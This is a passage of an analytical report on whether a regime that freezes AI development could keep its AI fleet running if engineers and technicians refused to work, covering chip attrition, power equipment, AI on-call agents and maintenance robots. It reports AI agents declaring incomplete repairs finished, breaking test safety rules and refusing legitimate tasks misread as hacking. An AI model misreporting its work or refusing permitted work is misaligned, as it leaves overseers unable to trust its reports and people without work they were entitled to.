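A simple model turns these rates into lifetimes. If a regime starts with N0 chips and gets no new ones, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N0·exp(−λt)

where λ is the attrition rate, written as a fraction (0.09 for 9 percent). The model assumes that every working chip runs the same risk of failing at any moment, whatever its age. The fleet halves every ln 2/λ years, or about 0.69 divided by λ.

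If staff repair a share r of failed chips and return them to service, the rate λ falls to λ(1 − r), so repairing 90 percent of failures makes the fleet last ten times as long. The table also shows the time until 60 percent of the chips are left, which is the level the regime needed in the earlier hypothetical case.

| Attrition rate | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half-life | Time until 60% are left |
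|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 74% | 23 years | 17 years |
| 9% | 91% | 64% | 41% | 7.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 24% | 79% | 30% | 9% | 2.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 3%, with 90% repaired | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 231 years | 170 years |
| 9%, with 90% repaired | 99% | 96% | 91% | 77 years | 57 years |
| 24%, with 90% repaired | 98% | 89% | 79% | 29 years | 21 years |

The 3 percent rate is the top of the plausible range for Delta's H100s, 9 percent is Shilov's reading of the Llama 3 run, and 24 percent is IBM's crash rate with no repairs. Something else would end the fleet's life before it reached the half-lives of 77 or 231 years. The 3 percent row with repairs is also too optimistic, because Delta's operators replaced only chips that resets had not fixed. The most useful comparison is between the two 24 percent rows, which describe the same servers with and without a repair crew.

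When a crew can already repair most failed servers, a small change in its skill greatly changes how long the fleet lasts. Based on IBM's numbers, the fleet's half-life is 14 years if the crew repairs 80 percent of failed servers and twice that if it repairs 90 percent.

Chips also fail much more slowly than the earlier hypothetical case assumed. At a failure rate of 24 percent a year, that regime would lose about 66 chips a day at first instead of 1,000, and it would have a little over two years before harm instead of 40 days. Only faults that halt machines whose hardware still works, such as a run of crashes that nobody clears, could shorten that time to weeks.

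The model's main weakness is that it assumes a constant risk of failure. Engineers usually expect hardware failures to follow a bathtub curve, with many early failures from manufacturing defects, a long quiet period and then a rise as parts wear out. Titan's failures clustered around three and a half years, and earlier research had linked them to failing resistors on the GPU boards. A shared defect like this could ruin a large part of a fleet within a year or two, even if few chips had failed before then. All the data on H100s and B200s come from young machines, so they can't show whether a similar rise in failures will come later.

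Differences in reliability between servers cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose 5 percent of servers fail at a rate of 200 percent a year and the rest fail at 5 percent. The average rate measured over the first few weeks would be about 15 percent a year, which would suggest that 48 percent of the fleet would survive five years. In fact 74 percent would survive, because most of the unreliable servers would fail early and leave the reliable ones.

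### Making a fleet last longer

Crews can strip parts from dead machines. Suppose 240 servers have failed, 120 because of a GPU board, 80 because of memory and 40 because of a power supply. The 120 with bad boards still contain enough good memory and power supplies to revive the other 120. Stripping therefore cuts the losses from the total number of failures to the number caused by the most common broken part. It helps less if nearly every failure involves the same part, and at IBM the GPU board was the main cause of failure. Some newer designs also leave less to salvage. Delta's H100s sit in modules that join a GPU to a general-purpose processor, which leaves fewer connections to fail, but the regime may lose both halves if either one develops a fault.

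Complete spare servers can replace failed ones for a predictable time. IBM kept about 10 percent of its servers as a buffer. Without repairs, that buffer would cover all losses for 5 months at 24 percent annual attrition, 13 months at 9 percent and 40 months at 3 percent. A freezing regime may start with a much larger reserve because it can use as spares the chips that no longer train models or serve ordinary customers.

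Running the chips at reduced power should also help, since heat is a major cause of GPU failure. In *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, Clark, Min and colleagues (2025) expected Titan's GPUs to fail more often towards the top of the cabinet, where the air is warmest. Goedecke's survival figures fit this: GPUs at the top of the bottom cage were lost roughly five times as fast as those at its lowest level. Position may not be the only reason for that difference, and it is unclear how much longer an H100 would last at reduced power.

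Cutting power too far makes the chips too slow to be worth running that way. When a power-supply fault on one IBM server triggered a safety limit, its GPUs dropped from 400 watts to about 150 and the server ran roughly three times slower. A regime with 40 percent of its chips to spare could accept the slowdown from a milder cut, or switch some machines off and keep them for later.

The easiest measure may be to stop using the least reliable machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times its operators excluded a server from a job. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong numbers to seven servers. Retiring a few per cent of a fleet could therefore remove a large share of the repair work, and the retired machines would supply parts for the rest.

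But operators have to find the bad machines first. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) notes that these can't be identified in advance, so a common approach is to keep a score of each server's failures and retire any server whose score passes a threshold. Tests can miss a real fault or flag a healthy server as faulty. Lablup's operators also excluded servers for being slow or as a precaution, so their count of excluded servers is only a rough guide to how much hardware was defective.

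### Why inference tolerates losses better than training

In most large training runs, all the chips work on the same model together. They repeatedly exchange results, and none can continue until all have finished the current step. When one chip fails, the whole job stops, reloads its last saved state and repeats the work done since that save.

Failures take up a larger share of training time as the number of chips grows. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes, which leaves only 44 percent of the time for useful training. They raised this to 80 percent by dividing the chips into groups, so that the others can keep training while one recovers. Large training runs are therefore possible despite failures, but a regime needs skilled engineers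 to limit the lost time.

Inference is easier because a service runs many separate copies of a finished model. If a chip fails, the copy using it stops, and the software sends new requests to other copies. Nobody has to repeat weeks of work, because the weights do not change while the model answers questions.

A single copy of a model can often keep running without the failed chip. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a service that ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 on 80 Huawei chips. Its method moves unfinished requests to healthy chips, removes the failed one from the communication network and resumes in 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart.

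The method benefits from DeepSeek V3's design as a mixture of experts, which divides part of the model's weights among many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. If a chip failure removes some experts, the service can switch to duplicates kept on other chips, reload the missing weights from disk or use the next-best experts instead. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 lost very little accuracy with one thirty-second of its experts missing. They designed the method for isolated chip failures, so it would not keep a service running through a network breakdown or the loss of several servers at once.

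Chip failures disrupt running a model far less than training one. Suppose 100,000 chips run 1,250 copies of a model on 80 chips each, and one chip fails every 18 minutes. Even if each failure forces a full restart of the affected copy, the fleet loses less than 0.01 percent of its capacity to restarts. An ordinary training run would lose 56 percent of its time to the same failures.

Faulty arithmetic is also less dangerous in inference than in training. A chip that produces wrong numbers without raising an error can corrupt the weights of a model in training, and Meta's engineers spent between several hours and several days tracing such cases. During inference, the same chip would spoil some answers but leave the stored weights intact. A regime that freezes its models can therefore get useful work from ageing chips that would hinder a regime trying to improve its models.

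### Batteries, turbines and cooling

Chips may not be the first equipment to wear out. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, interviewed more than three dozen power experts and found that batteries, generators and cooling systems were failing far sooner than expected. Operators have sometimes had to replace batteries within months or even weeks. Cranks have broken off small gas engines. One person said gas turbines had cracked at Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, and another said the same had happened at smaller sites in Britain. Someone involved in financing data centres said some were running only about 80 percent of the time.

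During training, hundreds of thousands of GPUs can speed up and slow down together within milliseconds, and power demand may briefly exceed a site's design capacity by as much as 50 percent. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes swings of tens of megawatts on a much smaller cluster, for example when all the chips paused to save their progress. Engines and turbines handle these swings poorly, and worn electrical parts can cause electrical flashes that also damage the chips.

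These reports show that the problem is real, but not how common it is, because they give no failure rates. Some of the people Malik quotes sell equipment for smoothing power supplies. Builders have been building data centres in a hurry, often with too little of that equipment, so later sites may do better.

A regime that froze development and only ran finished models would put much less strain on its power equipment, because training causes the largest swings in demand. Requests from many users start and finish at different times, so their demand tends to even out. A regime that kept training on its installed chips would keep wearing out its batteries and generators. It could smooth demand by giving idle chips meaningless calculations, as some operators already do, but this wastes electricity. Sites that generate their own power, like the gas-fired campus Oracle plans in New Mexico, would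 be more exposed to these swings than sites on a strong grid.

Power and cooling failures also affect far more chips at once. The model can include them by adding the failure rates. Suppose 3 percent of chips fail each year, and 10 percent of data halls shut down each year because nobody can replace a transformer or a large pump. The fleet then shrinks by about 13 percent a year, and its half-life drops from 23 years to a little over five. The 10 percent is only an illustration, and backup equipment would lower it. Still, once chip attrition is down to a few percent a year, a regime would gain more from a spare transformer than from another pallet of GPUs.

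### Economic life and physical life

Investors often say that an AI chip lasts only a few years, and they may be right about its economic life, which ends when the owner would do better to give the chip's space and electricity to a newer one. Goedecke cites an estimate that Nvidia's B100 uses twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. A company short of electricity would therefore get two and a half times as much computing by replacing its A100s, even if all of them still worked. Similarly, the owners of the Titan supercomputer retired it because a newer one was a better use of their money and staff.

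A freezing regime has no newer chips to install, so its old ones stay worth running until they break or it needs the electricity for something else. It also doesn't have to make a profit or satisfy lenders. Accounting lifetimes and resale prices are therefore poor guides to how long its AI would last. They matter more for a regime with rivals, because even if none of its chips failed, it would get less computing from each megawatt than states that kept buying new ones.

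## Can AI find and fix software faults without human staff?

Worn-out chips might take years to weaken a freezing regime, but a software fault can stop thousands of undamaged chips within minutes. The on-call engineers who fix these faults lose much of their leverage if AI agents (models that use tools and carry out a series of actions) can do the same work.

In tests from 2026, the best agents repaired more than half of the incidents when given them one at a time. When about sixty faults occurred within an hour, agents built on weaker models fixed almost none of them in time. Companies already let agents do much of the investigation, but an engineer usually decides what to change.

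### From alert to verified repair

An on-call engineer starts work when monitoring software raises an alert and finishes when the service is healthy and stays healthy. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) staged an incident that shows the steps in between. They ran a small online shop made up of 11 cooperating programs, or services, and gave the checkout service a bad image tag, the label that determines which packaged version of a program the machines load. Four other faults were active at the time.

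Whoever is on call must first decide whether the alerts are real and which of them have the same cause, because a broken checkout can also set off alarms in services that depend on it. They then look for the cause by reading logs and measurements and checking what has changed recently. Next they choose a remedy, which here is a rollback to the previous version, because restarting the checkout service would only reload the bad one. Finally, somebody has to watch the service for a while, since the repair may not last.

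An AI agent did all of this without help. It rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and within eight minutes a health check showed that the checkout had recovered. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did worse with the same kind of fault in another shop. It identified the affected service, but it first tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch that the test's safety rules rejected, and then rolled the service back too late for it to count.

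Engineers distinguish diagnosis (finding the cause) from mitigation (stopping the harm). Rolling back to the previous version can mitigate an incident before anyone knows what was wrong with the new one.

### One incident at a time

Tian and colleagues introduced one fault after another. Two other tests from 2026 gave agents one incident at a time on live copies of online services. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) used 90 problems, most of them with a single fault. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used 20 tasks and checked the repairs more strictly.

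| Test | What the agent faces | Models tested | Time limit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, by Clark and colleagues | 90 separate problems | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | 30 minutes | 72.6% diagnosed, 78.5% mitigated |
| Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues | 20 separate tasks, 12 of them with several faults | Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 minutes | 64.3% repaired |
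| SRE-Marathon, by Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | 110 seconds of work every two minutes | 41.3 points out of 100 |

The two SREGym percentages come from different agents. No agent got both the diagnosis and the repair right in more than 60.7 percent of runs. Clark and colleagues also added harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself, and every agent's diagnoses got worse. The agents tended to focus on the first odd thing they found. They still mitigated 22 to 62 percent of the failures they had misdiagnosed, often because they saw that the problem persisted and tried something else.

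The agents did much worse on the thirteen problems involving kinds of failure that earlier tests had left out. Claude Code's full success rate was 60.8 percent on problems taken from older tests and 28.2 percent on these. In one problem, a disk returned occasional read errors. Two agents tried it three times each, but they blamed the application and never proposed examining the disk. That is a bad sign for keeping AI running on ageing machines, because hardware will cause a growing share of their software faults.

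Newer models have improved quickly on the easier faults. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an on-call agent from the software company Cognition and reports its results on SREGym-Lite, a selection of 17 faults. The best published scores were 45.1 percent with Claude Sonnet 5, 76.5 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent with both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, all within a few months. Cognition ran the evaluation itself, but a rival company's agent also reached 100 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

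The same two models did much worse on Incident-Arena, where GPT-6 Astra repaired 59 percent of incidents and Claude Opus 5.5 54 percent, averaged over their settings for how long to reason. Fu and colleagues accepted a repair only if the service worked under continuing traffic, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, and the agent had changed nothing outside the task's limits.

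Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, but they often failed even after finding the full fix. In 1,638 attempts they made every change in the reference solution, and 672 of those attempts failed. In about half of the 672, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a queue of delayed work was still clearing. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, sometimes by continuing to adjust a setting it had already fixed. Longer reasoning raised the pass rate only from 39.2 percent at the lowest setting to 43.8 percent at the highest, while more than doubling the cost of an attempt.

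If no engineers are there to check its work, an agent that wrongly reports success may be worse than one that gives up.

These scores are easier to interpret alongside human results, which *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides for databases. Across 106 scenarios, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9 percent. Over 848 runs, the automated systems found the right diagnosis in 32.7 percent but made a safe repair in only 12.4 percent. This is the clearest evidence that engineers still have skills they could withhold. However, the results date from July 2026, and two of the eight automated systems used GPT-5.5, which is older than the models that later completed SREGym-Lite. *DiagDBench* (2026), a larger database test from November, also found persistent limits in the agents it evaluated.

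### Why scores fall when faults overlap

In SRE-Marathon, the agents got no description of the problem, only a growing list of alerts. Faults came faster as the hour went on, and on average about six were active at once. Each lasted between four and twelve minutes before the test removed it.

Tian and colleagues awarded up to one point per fault in three equal steps. With a, b and c each equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, a fault earned

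(a + ab + abc) / 3

where a stands for linking the fault to the right alerts, b for locating its cause and c for repairing it in time. The score is the average over all faults, multiplied by 100, and an agent that attempted a forbidden action would lose half of it. An agent that located every fault and repaired none would therefore score 67. The best agent linked 77.5 percent of faults to their alerts, located 49.1 percent and repaired 1.7 percent, so nearly all of its 41.3 points came from diagnosis. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent. In more than 3,000 attempts across the main runs, agents took only three faults through all three steps.

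When faults overlap, it is harder to tell which one caused an alert. In the three applications, between 39 and 76 percent of alerts could have come from more than one active fault. Repairs are also harder to judge, because a service may look just as broken after a correct fix if a second fault is still affecting it. An agent may fix one fault and miss the other. On Incident-Arena's tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts. Of those 595, the agents declared 549 complete, and 15 passed.

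The agents also have little time. Each turn allows 110 seconds of work, or about 18 seconds per fault when six are active, and an agent gets between two and six turns before a fault disappears. As the load grew, the agents mostly wrote more reports. One went from about 4 reports per turn to more than 35 but made hardly any more repairs. Some repairs did damage. When running on Kimi K2.5, four of the agents left users worse off than if nobody had touched the system, in one case by 50 percent. The same four agents left users better off when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

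One agent's score fell as the number of faults rose, from 38.9 in runs with five faults to 34.8 with ten and 25.4 in the full marathon. The share of faults it handled completely fell from 16.7 percent to 6.7 percent to zero. The short runs differed from the long ones in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline. But some decline is unavoidable when a service works only if every fault is fixed. An agent with an 80 percent chance of repairing each fault has only a 33 percent chance of repairing all five.

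Tian and colleagues chose a rate of sixty faults an hour, far more than a normal operator would see, to put agents under stress. A walkout could cause the same problem more slowly. Suppose a fleet has ten serious software faults a week, AI repairs eight and nobody repairs the other two. After ten weeks, twenty faults are open, and each makes the next one harder to diagnose. The regime could prevent this with enough loyal engineers to handle two faults a week instead of ten, but those two would be the hard ones, which usually need the most experienced people.

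### How far the scores carry over to real operations

The tests probably understate what the strongest current models can do. Newer models have since overtaken those used in SREGym and SRE-Marathon, and the jump in scores on SREGym-Lite shows how large the difference can be. SRE-Marathon also allowed less than $8 of computing per run. Its successful repairs typically took seven to thirteen minutes, longer than many of the faults lasted, so the low repair rate partly reflects the deadlines. Human engineers might also do badly under those rules. In Incident-Arena, some models occasionally refused a task because their safeguards misclassified it as hacking, and Fu and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure after three retries.

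In other respects the tests are easier than real operations. Someone chose each fault and confirmed that it could be repaired. The applications are shops, chat systems and booking services with at most a few dozen parts, and the agents have well-labelled measurements of every part. None of the three tests includes an AI service running on thousands of GPUs.

Some faults in such a service are only partly in software. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines 72,550 repair tickets from one of Meta's AI platforms over four years. In 49 percent of them, the fault had spread between layers, for instance from a chip to the firmware that monitors it and then to the software that assigns work. Tickets confined to one layer took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, while those that crossed all four layers took 36.5.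 An agent that can only read logs and change settings could not finish many of these repairs, and as the disk test showed, it may not suspect the hardware at all.

### AI on call at real companies

Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude running, answered no in the March 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, even though Anthropic has cheap access to its own models and strong reasons to automate its on-call work. Palcuie rates Claude as superhuman at collecting evidence, because it can search many logs at once, but less reliable at working out what the evidence means.

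One recurring failure involves the cache, where the service stores finished calculations for reuse. When the cache breaks, the chips have to redo that work, and requests and errors rise together on the graphs. Claude repeatedly concluded that too many users had arrived and that the company needed more servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. Written instructions could cover this case, but not the many others in which two things rise together and neither causes the other.

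In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes how another team there has since gone further by making Claude the first responder for the systems that build and test the company's code. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. One evening a colleague reported that 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on or off, which someone had turned on that morning. Claude said it would be safe to turn the flag off. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the errors had stopped. When a fix needs new code, Claude often writes it, and the engineer on call reviews and installs it.

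The closest published match to a regime's situation comes from Amazon, where an agent monitors a service that runs AI models. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's answers began to stall halfway through. The agent added a diagnosis to the ticket in 13 minutes and 35 seconds, and the engineer only had to decide what to do next. The agent can read Amazon's cloud accounts but not change them, and it relies on 107 written playbooks and hundreds of corrections, all of which depend on human engineers.

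Some companies let agents respond to faults themselves. Telstra, the Australian telecommunications company, has tried out agents that detect an outage and move important network applications to healthy hardware, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Rachleff and colleagues report that Cognition's agent handled half of the incidents at one customer, AngelList, from start to finish. An executive at another customer, Reducto, said its engineers mostly no longer get paged. Cognition chose these examples to sell a product. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, found that every report of such agents in production came from the operator that had built them, and that nobody had independently repeated the results.

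Specialists disagree about how much control AI should have over the last step, fixing the fault. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a podcast from November, Nawaz Dhandala, whose company sells monitoring software, would put an AI agent on call today, though he would not have done so six months earlier. He would still have a person approve the fix. The host doubted that agents could repair and release software without human involvement within the next few years. Salter (2026), in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, quotes the incident specialist Beth Adele Long, who would give AI read-only access during incidents because any useful power to make changes is probably also dangerous.

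These limits reflect what companies are willing to risk as well as what AI can do. A company with engineers on hand gains little by letting an agent make changes unsupervised, and a bad change could drive customers away. A regime whose engineers had walked out would have nobody else to do the work, so it would probably hand over control much sooner and accept more outages. AI could therefore replace more on-call work in an emergency than companies allow today.

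Relying on AI to fix faults also reduces the number of people who can fix them without it. Palcuie worries that junior engineers will no longer learn from easy incidents and that senior engineers will lose practice. Although a regime would then need fewer people, it would also have fewer to choose from, and each remaining expert would have more leverage.

### What freezing removes

Many outages begin when somebody changes something. Tian and colleagues based their mix of faults on Ghosh and colleagues' 2022 study of serious incidents at a large cloud service. Code bugs caused 27.0 percent of those incidents, configuration bugs caused 12.5 percent, and deployment (installing new versions) caused 13.2 percent. The rest came from failures in other services, infrastructure, databases, networks and authentication.

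A company that wants to build better AI cannot avoid this risk, because it has to keep changing its code and every change may introduce a fault. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. A regime that freezes development still has to make some changes, such as security patches and new settings to work around failed machines, but it can make them rarely and test them for weeks.

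Old code can still fail in new circumstances. On New Year's Eve 2025, Anthropic's service began returning errors because of a bug in image-processing code. The code had been in place for weeks, but nobody had triggered the bug before. Claude found that the failed requests came from about 200 accounts, all sending exactly 22 images, and that these accounts belonged to a batch of about 4,000 that looked fraudulent. Freezing the software would not have removed the bug, and users and attackers can still change what they send to a frozen system.

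Freezing also removes the incidents that AI handles best. Early in an investigation, it often helps most to ask what changed, and if a recent update caused the fault, simply rolling it back may fix it. The remaining incidents have less obvious causes. Suppose a fleet has 100 serious incidents a year, 53 of them due to changes, and AI can repair 80 percent of those but only 40 percent of the others. That leaves about 39 for people. If freezing prevents three-quarters of the incidents due to changes, the total falls from 100 to about 60, but the number left for people falls only from about 39 to 31.

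That number should fall further over time, because in a system that rarely changes, the same faults return and a playbook written after the first occurrence stays correct. Somarouthu describes how closed tickets become a searchable archive, so when an alarm repeats, the agent starts from the previous answer. Such notes go out of date at a fast-moving company, but under a frozen regime they could accumulate for years. Even fixed rules do fairly well when faults are familiar. A script with no AI model came second in SRE-Marathon with 33.5 points, though it too repaired only 2.4 percent of faults in time.

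Freezing therefore weakens the on-call engineers' leverage gradually. They are most valuable in the first months, while the playbooks are incomplete and faults from the last round of changes are still appearing. A regime that keeps training better models on its installed chips will still need the engineers because its software keeps changing.

### When the outage stops the AI

An AI cannot repair an outage that has stopped it. Palcuie's job includes fixing Claude without its help when the service goes down. Amazon's agent has a similar weakness, because it runs on Kiro, the coding service whose incidents it investigates. If one model fails, the agent can switch to another, since Kiro offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several Chinese developers. But a fault in the part of the service that carries all requests would stop the agent when the engineers needed it.

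A separate backup reduces this problem. It would be another copy of the model with its own chips, power, network connection and login system, and access to the main system's logs. If a copy needs 80 chips, as in the DeepSeek V3 service described earlier, two spare copies would use only 0.16 percent of a fleet of 100,000 chips. Once the backup has revived one copy on the main system, that copy can help repair the rest.

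The value of a backup depends on how independent it is of the main system. Suppose each is down 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If one in ten of the main system's outages also stops the backup, it is more than nine hours. An expired certificate, a faulty driver or a bad update could stop both at once. Operators can keep the backup on an older version and update it later, which is easier when neither system changes much.

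The repair agent may itself be the weakness that the main system and the backup share, because an agent with permission to change both could disable both with one mistaken repair. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares an AI agent on call to an automatic control system and regards such agents as perhaps the most complex software ever built. Kulkarni and colleagues cite an analysis of hundreds of cloud outages in which automated responses caused about 30 percent of cascading failures.

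A regime that holds the model's weights can set up as many backups as it has chips for. One that rents its AI from an outside company would have to rely on a second supplier or a weaker model of its own. Either way, the backup has to reach the broken machines through a network. If a wrong setting has cut off both the site's main connection and its separate emergency connection, somebody has to go into the building and plug a cable into the equipment.

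## Who does the physical repairs if technicians refuse?

An AI agent can restart a server or move work away from it, but a person or robot has to replace a failed part. If technicians refused to work, a regime could turn to robots or other people. In late 2026, robots can do only a small part of the work, slowly and under supervision. Untrained people are a closer substitute, especially if an AI tells them what to do.

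### From reseating a part to servicing switchgear

Repairing a network link gets harder with each step. Longer links are optical fibres that plug into transceivers, small modules that convert electrical signals to light and back. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe what technicians at Microsoft do when a link fails. They first reseat the transceiver, which means pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, they clean the transceiver and the end of the fibre, because a speck of dirt can make a link fail on and off. Next, they replace the transceiver or the cable, and a new cable may have to run through trunks above the racks. The last resort is to replace the network card or the switch.

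Other repairs vary just as much in how hard they are for a robot. The table roughly ranks five jobs, from easiest to hardest, on equipment designed for human hands.

| Job | What it involves | Difficulty for a robot | Danger to a novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a power supply | Sliding out a module by its handle and sliding in a spare | Low | Low in most current servers |
| Reseating a board | Pulling out a heavy server, releasing latches, pressing the board evenly into its socket | Moderate | Moderate, mainly from lifting; the board is at more risk |
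| Swapping a cable | Finding one port among hundreds, releasing the plug, threading a new cable past its neighbours | High | Low, but it is easy to disturb other links |
| Mending a coolant leak | Finding the leak, closing valves, replacing a hose or seal, refilling the loop | Very high | High, because liquid may reach live equipment |
| Servicing switchgear, the cabinets of breakers that control a building's power | Isolating a circuit, proving that it is dead, testing or replacing a breaker | Very high | Severe; a mistake can kill |

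Cooling and power repairs, which can least wait, are also the ones that suit robots and novices worst.

Repairing racks may also become more dangerous. SignalBase, which tracks start-up funding, notes that reaching in to swap a part becomes hazardous as racks move to 800-volt direct current. A regime that stopped upgrading its hardware before that change would keep the safer racks.

### Meta's robot trials

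In August 2026, WIRED reported, based on interviews with current and former workers, that Meta was testing robots for hands-on maintenance. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), Techstrong IT and tbreak summarise its findings.

| Machine | Task | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics | Swapping network cables | Altoona, Iowa | On trial since June 2025 |
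| Four-wheeled ABB robots with a jointed arm | Reseating components | New Albany, Ohio | On trial |
| Kinova Gen3 arm | Switching servers off and on | Not reported | On trial |
| Remote-controlled device | Pressing the power button on small computers | Not reported | In use |
| Self-driving tugger | Moving server racks | Several sites, including Iowa and Virginia | In use |
| Wheeled inventory robot | Tracking equipment | Several sites | In use; also on trial for inspecting failures |

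The machines in regular use mostly move things, count things or press buttons. Those that handle parts are slower than technicians and still need a person to supervise them. tbreak reports that people have to open doors for some robots and guide them between buildings. The inventory robot has trouble with corners and with cables on the floor, and its grayscale camera cannot distinguish a red warning light from a green one.

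Meta has also acknowledged internally that robots cannot do the intensive cabling for Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to TechRepublic. Technicians do much of that cabling during installation, so a freezing regime would avoid much of it, but installed cables would still fail. Helen Oleynikova, whose company Exclaim Robotics builds robots for this work, told WIRED that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

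A Meta worker told WIRED that a cable-swapping robot, if successful, could take over up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. Several outlets repeated the figure but changed its meaning. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* warned that robots could replace 80 percent of human roles. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* (2026) said routine tasks take up 80 percent of many workers' days, and Wilkins (2026), in *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers*, attached the figure to the Kinova arm. Meta has not endorsed the worker's estimate, and a company spokesperson said "we need more workers, not fewer".

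If the guess came true, a walkout by four-fifths of the technicians in those roles would probably fail, because the remaining fifth could do the work that the robots couldn't.

### How well robots handle cables

Laboratory tests show why cabling is difficult. He, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, built a small copy of a network rack and trained a robot arm to unplug a fibre connector, brush its tip on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The best of six set-ups scored 76 percent, but that score averages the success rates for grasping and reinserting the connector, so it overstates how often the robot finished the job. Grasping succeeded in 88 to 98 percent of attempts for that group of set-ups, which implies that the best one completed the whole task only 54 to 65 percent of the time.

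These were also the easiest conditions. Every neighbouring port was empty because the two-fingered gripper could not work among tightly packed cables. Small visual changes made the robot fail, including the removal of a red block that had been in the background during training.

A robot in *GaP* (2026) did better with USB-C cables, inserting them in 121 of 130 trials at about 30 seconds each. At that 93 percent success rate, the chance of plugging in seven cables in a row is about 60 percent, and the robot filled all seven ports in six of ten runs. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulation of Ethernet-style plugs, suggests that vision is part of the problem. Control programs with exact information about the simulated scene did the task reliably, while those that used camera images often reached the socket but failed to push the plug in.

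Microsoft's researchers have tried to avoid some of these difficulties with special tools. Hong and colleagues built a gripper that slides between cables and gently parts them before pulling out a transceiver. A separate machine cleans the transceiver and fibre. It inspects eight fibre cores in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and alerts a human if it cannot clean them. One of the main obstacles was that large data centres use dozens of transceiver designs.

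Hong and colleagues expect many small machines of this kind to do better than humanoid robots. Fingers fit badly between dense cables, and even a skilled person finds it hard to remove heavy parts from the top of a rack, which can be well over two metres tall. So a regime would not have to wait for a robot that can do everything a person can. One company plans to use humanoids at a Michigan data centre, according to Humanoid Guide's *Hyperscale Data plans OPR-R2 humanoid robot deployment*, but the plan is not evidence that the robots can repair anything.

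The robots' slowness matters less to a freezing regime than to Meta. Suppose a campus has 100,000 servers and 2 percent need a hands-on repair each month, or about 67 a day. A robot that takes three hours per repair and spends a third of the day charging could do about five a day, so 13 robots would keep up. Even if they repaired only half of the failed servers, the fleet would take twice as long to halve, according to the earlier model of a shrinking fleet.

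The need for supervision is a weaker protection than it sounds, because a few loyal operators in another city could supervise machines at several sites. Hong and colleagues rank automation from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where machines need no supervision. Meta's trials are around level 2, where a machine does particular tasks while a person watches it or steers it remotely.

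Technicians may also teach robots their skills before they refuse to work. He et al. needed only about 100 demonstrations by a person steering the robot arm for each of the three stages of their task. At two minutes each, that is about ten hours of work, and the recordings can still be used if the technician later walks out.

Robots break down too, so using them creates a new group of people who can refuse, the engineers who keep them running. Plans for data centres in orbit, where no technician can visit, depend on keeping robots working without anyone on site. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that space robots have swapped batteries and cameras under remote control, but that none of the missions it reviews has shown the repair of a disabled maintenance robot. On the ground, Duke Capital Partners' *Controls Engineer, Robotics*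 advertises a job designing the controls and safety systems of data-centre robots and keeping the robots available for work. A regime would need at least a few such engineers.

### Buildings designed for robots

A building's design can make a robot's job much easier. Yung writes that the operator Digital Edge has linked a robot to automatic doors and lifts so that it can move through the building unaided. This removes one of the problems Meta's robots have, and an owner could add such doors to an existing site.

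Japan's SoftBank has gone further by removing cables from the rack. In a design SoftBank (2025) announced in September 2025, a server draws power from metal bars at the back of the rack, connects to the cooling system through a fitting that a robot can push into place without seeing it, and communicates through an optical connector. A robot can then replace a server by sliding the old one out and another in. In December, SoftBank (2025) said it would test the reliability of the racks and the server-carrying robots at its Tomakomai site. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that the site was due to open before the end of March 2027.

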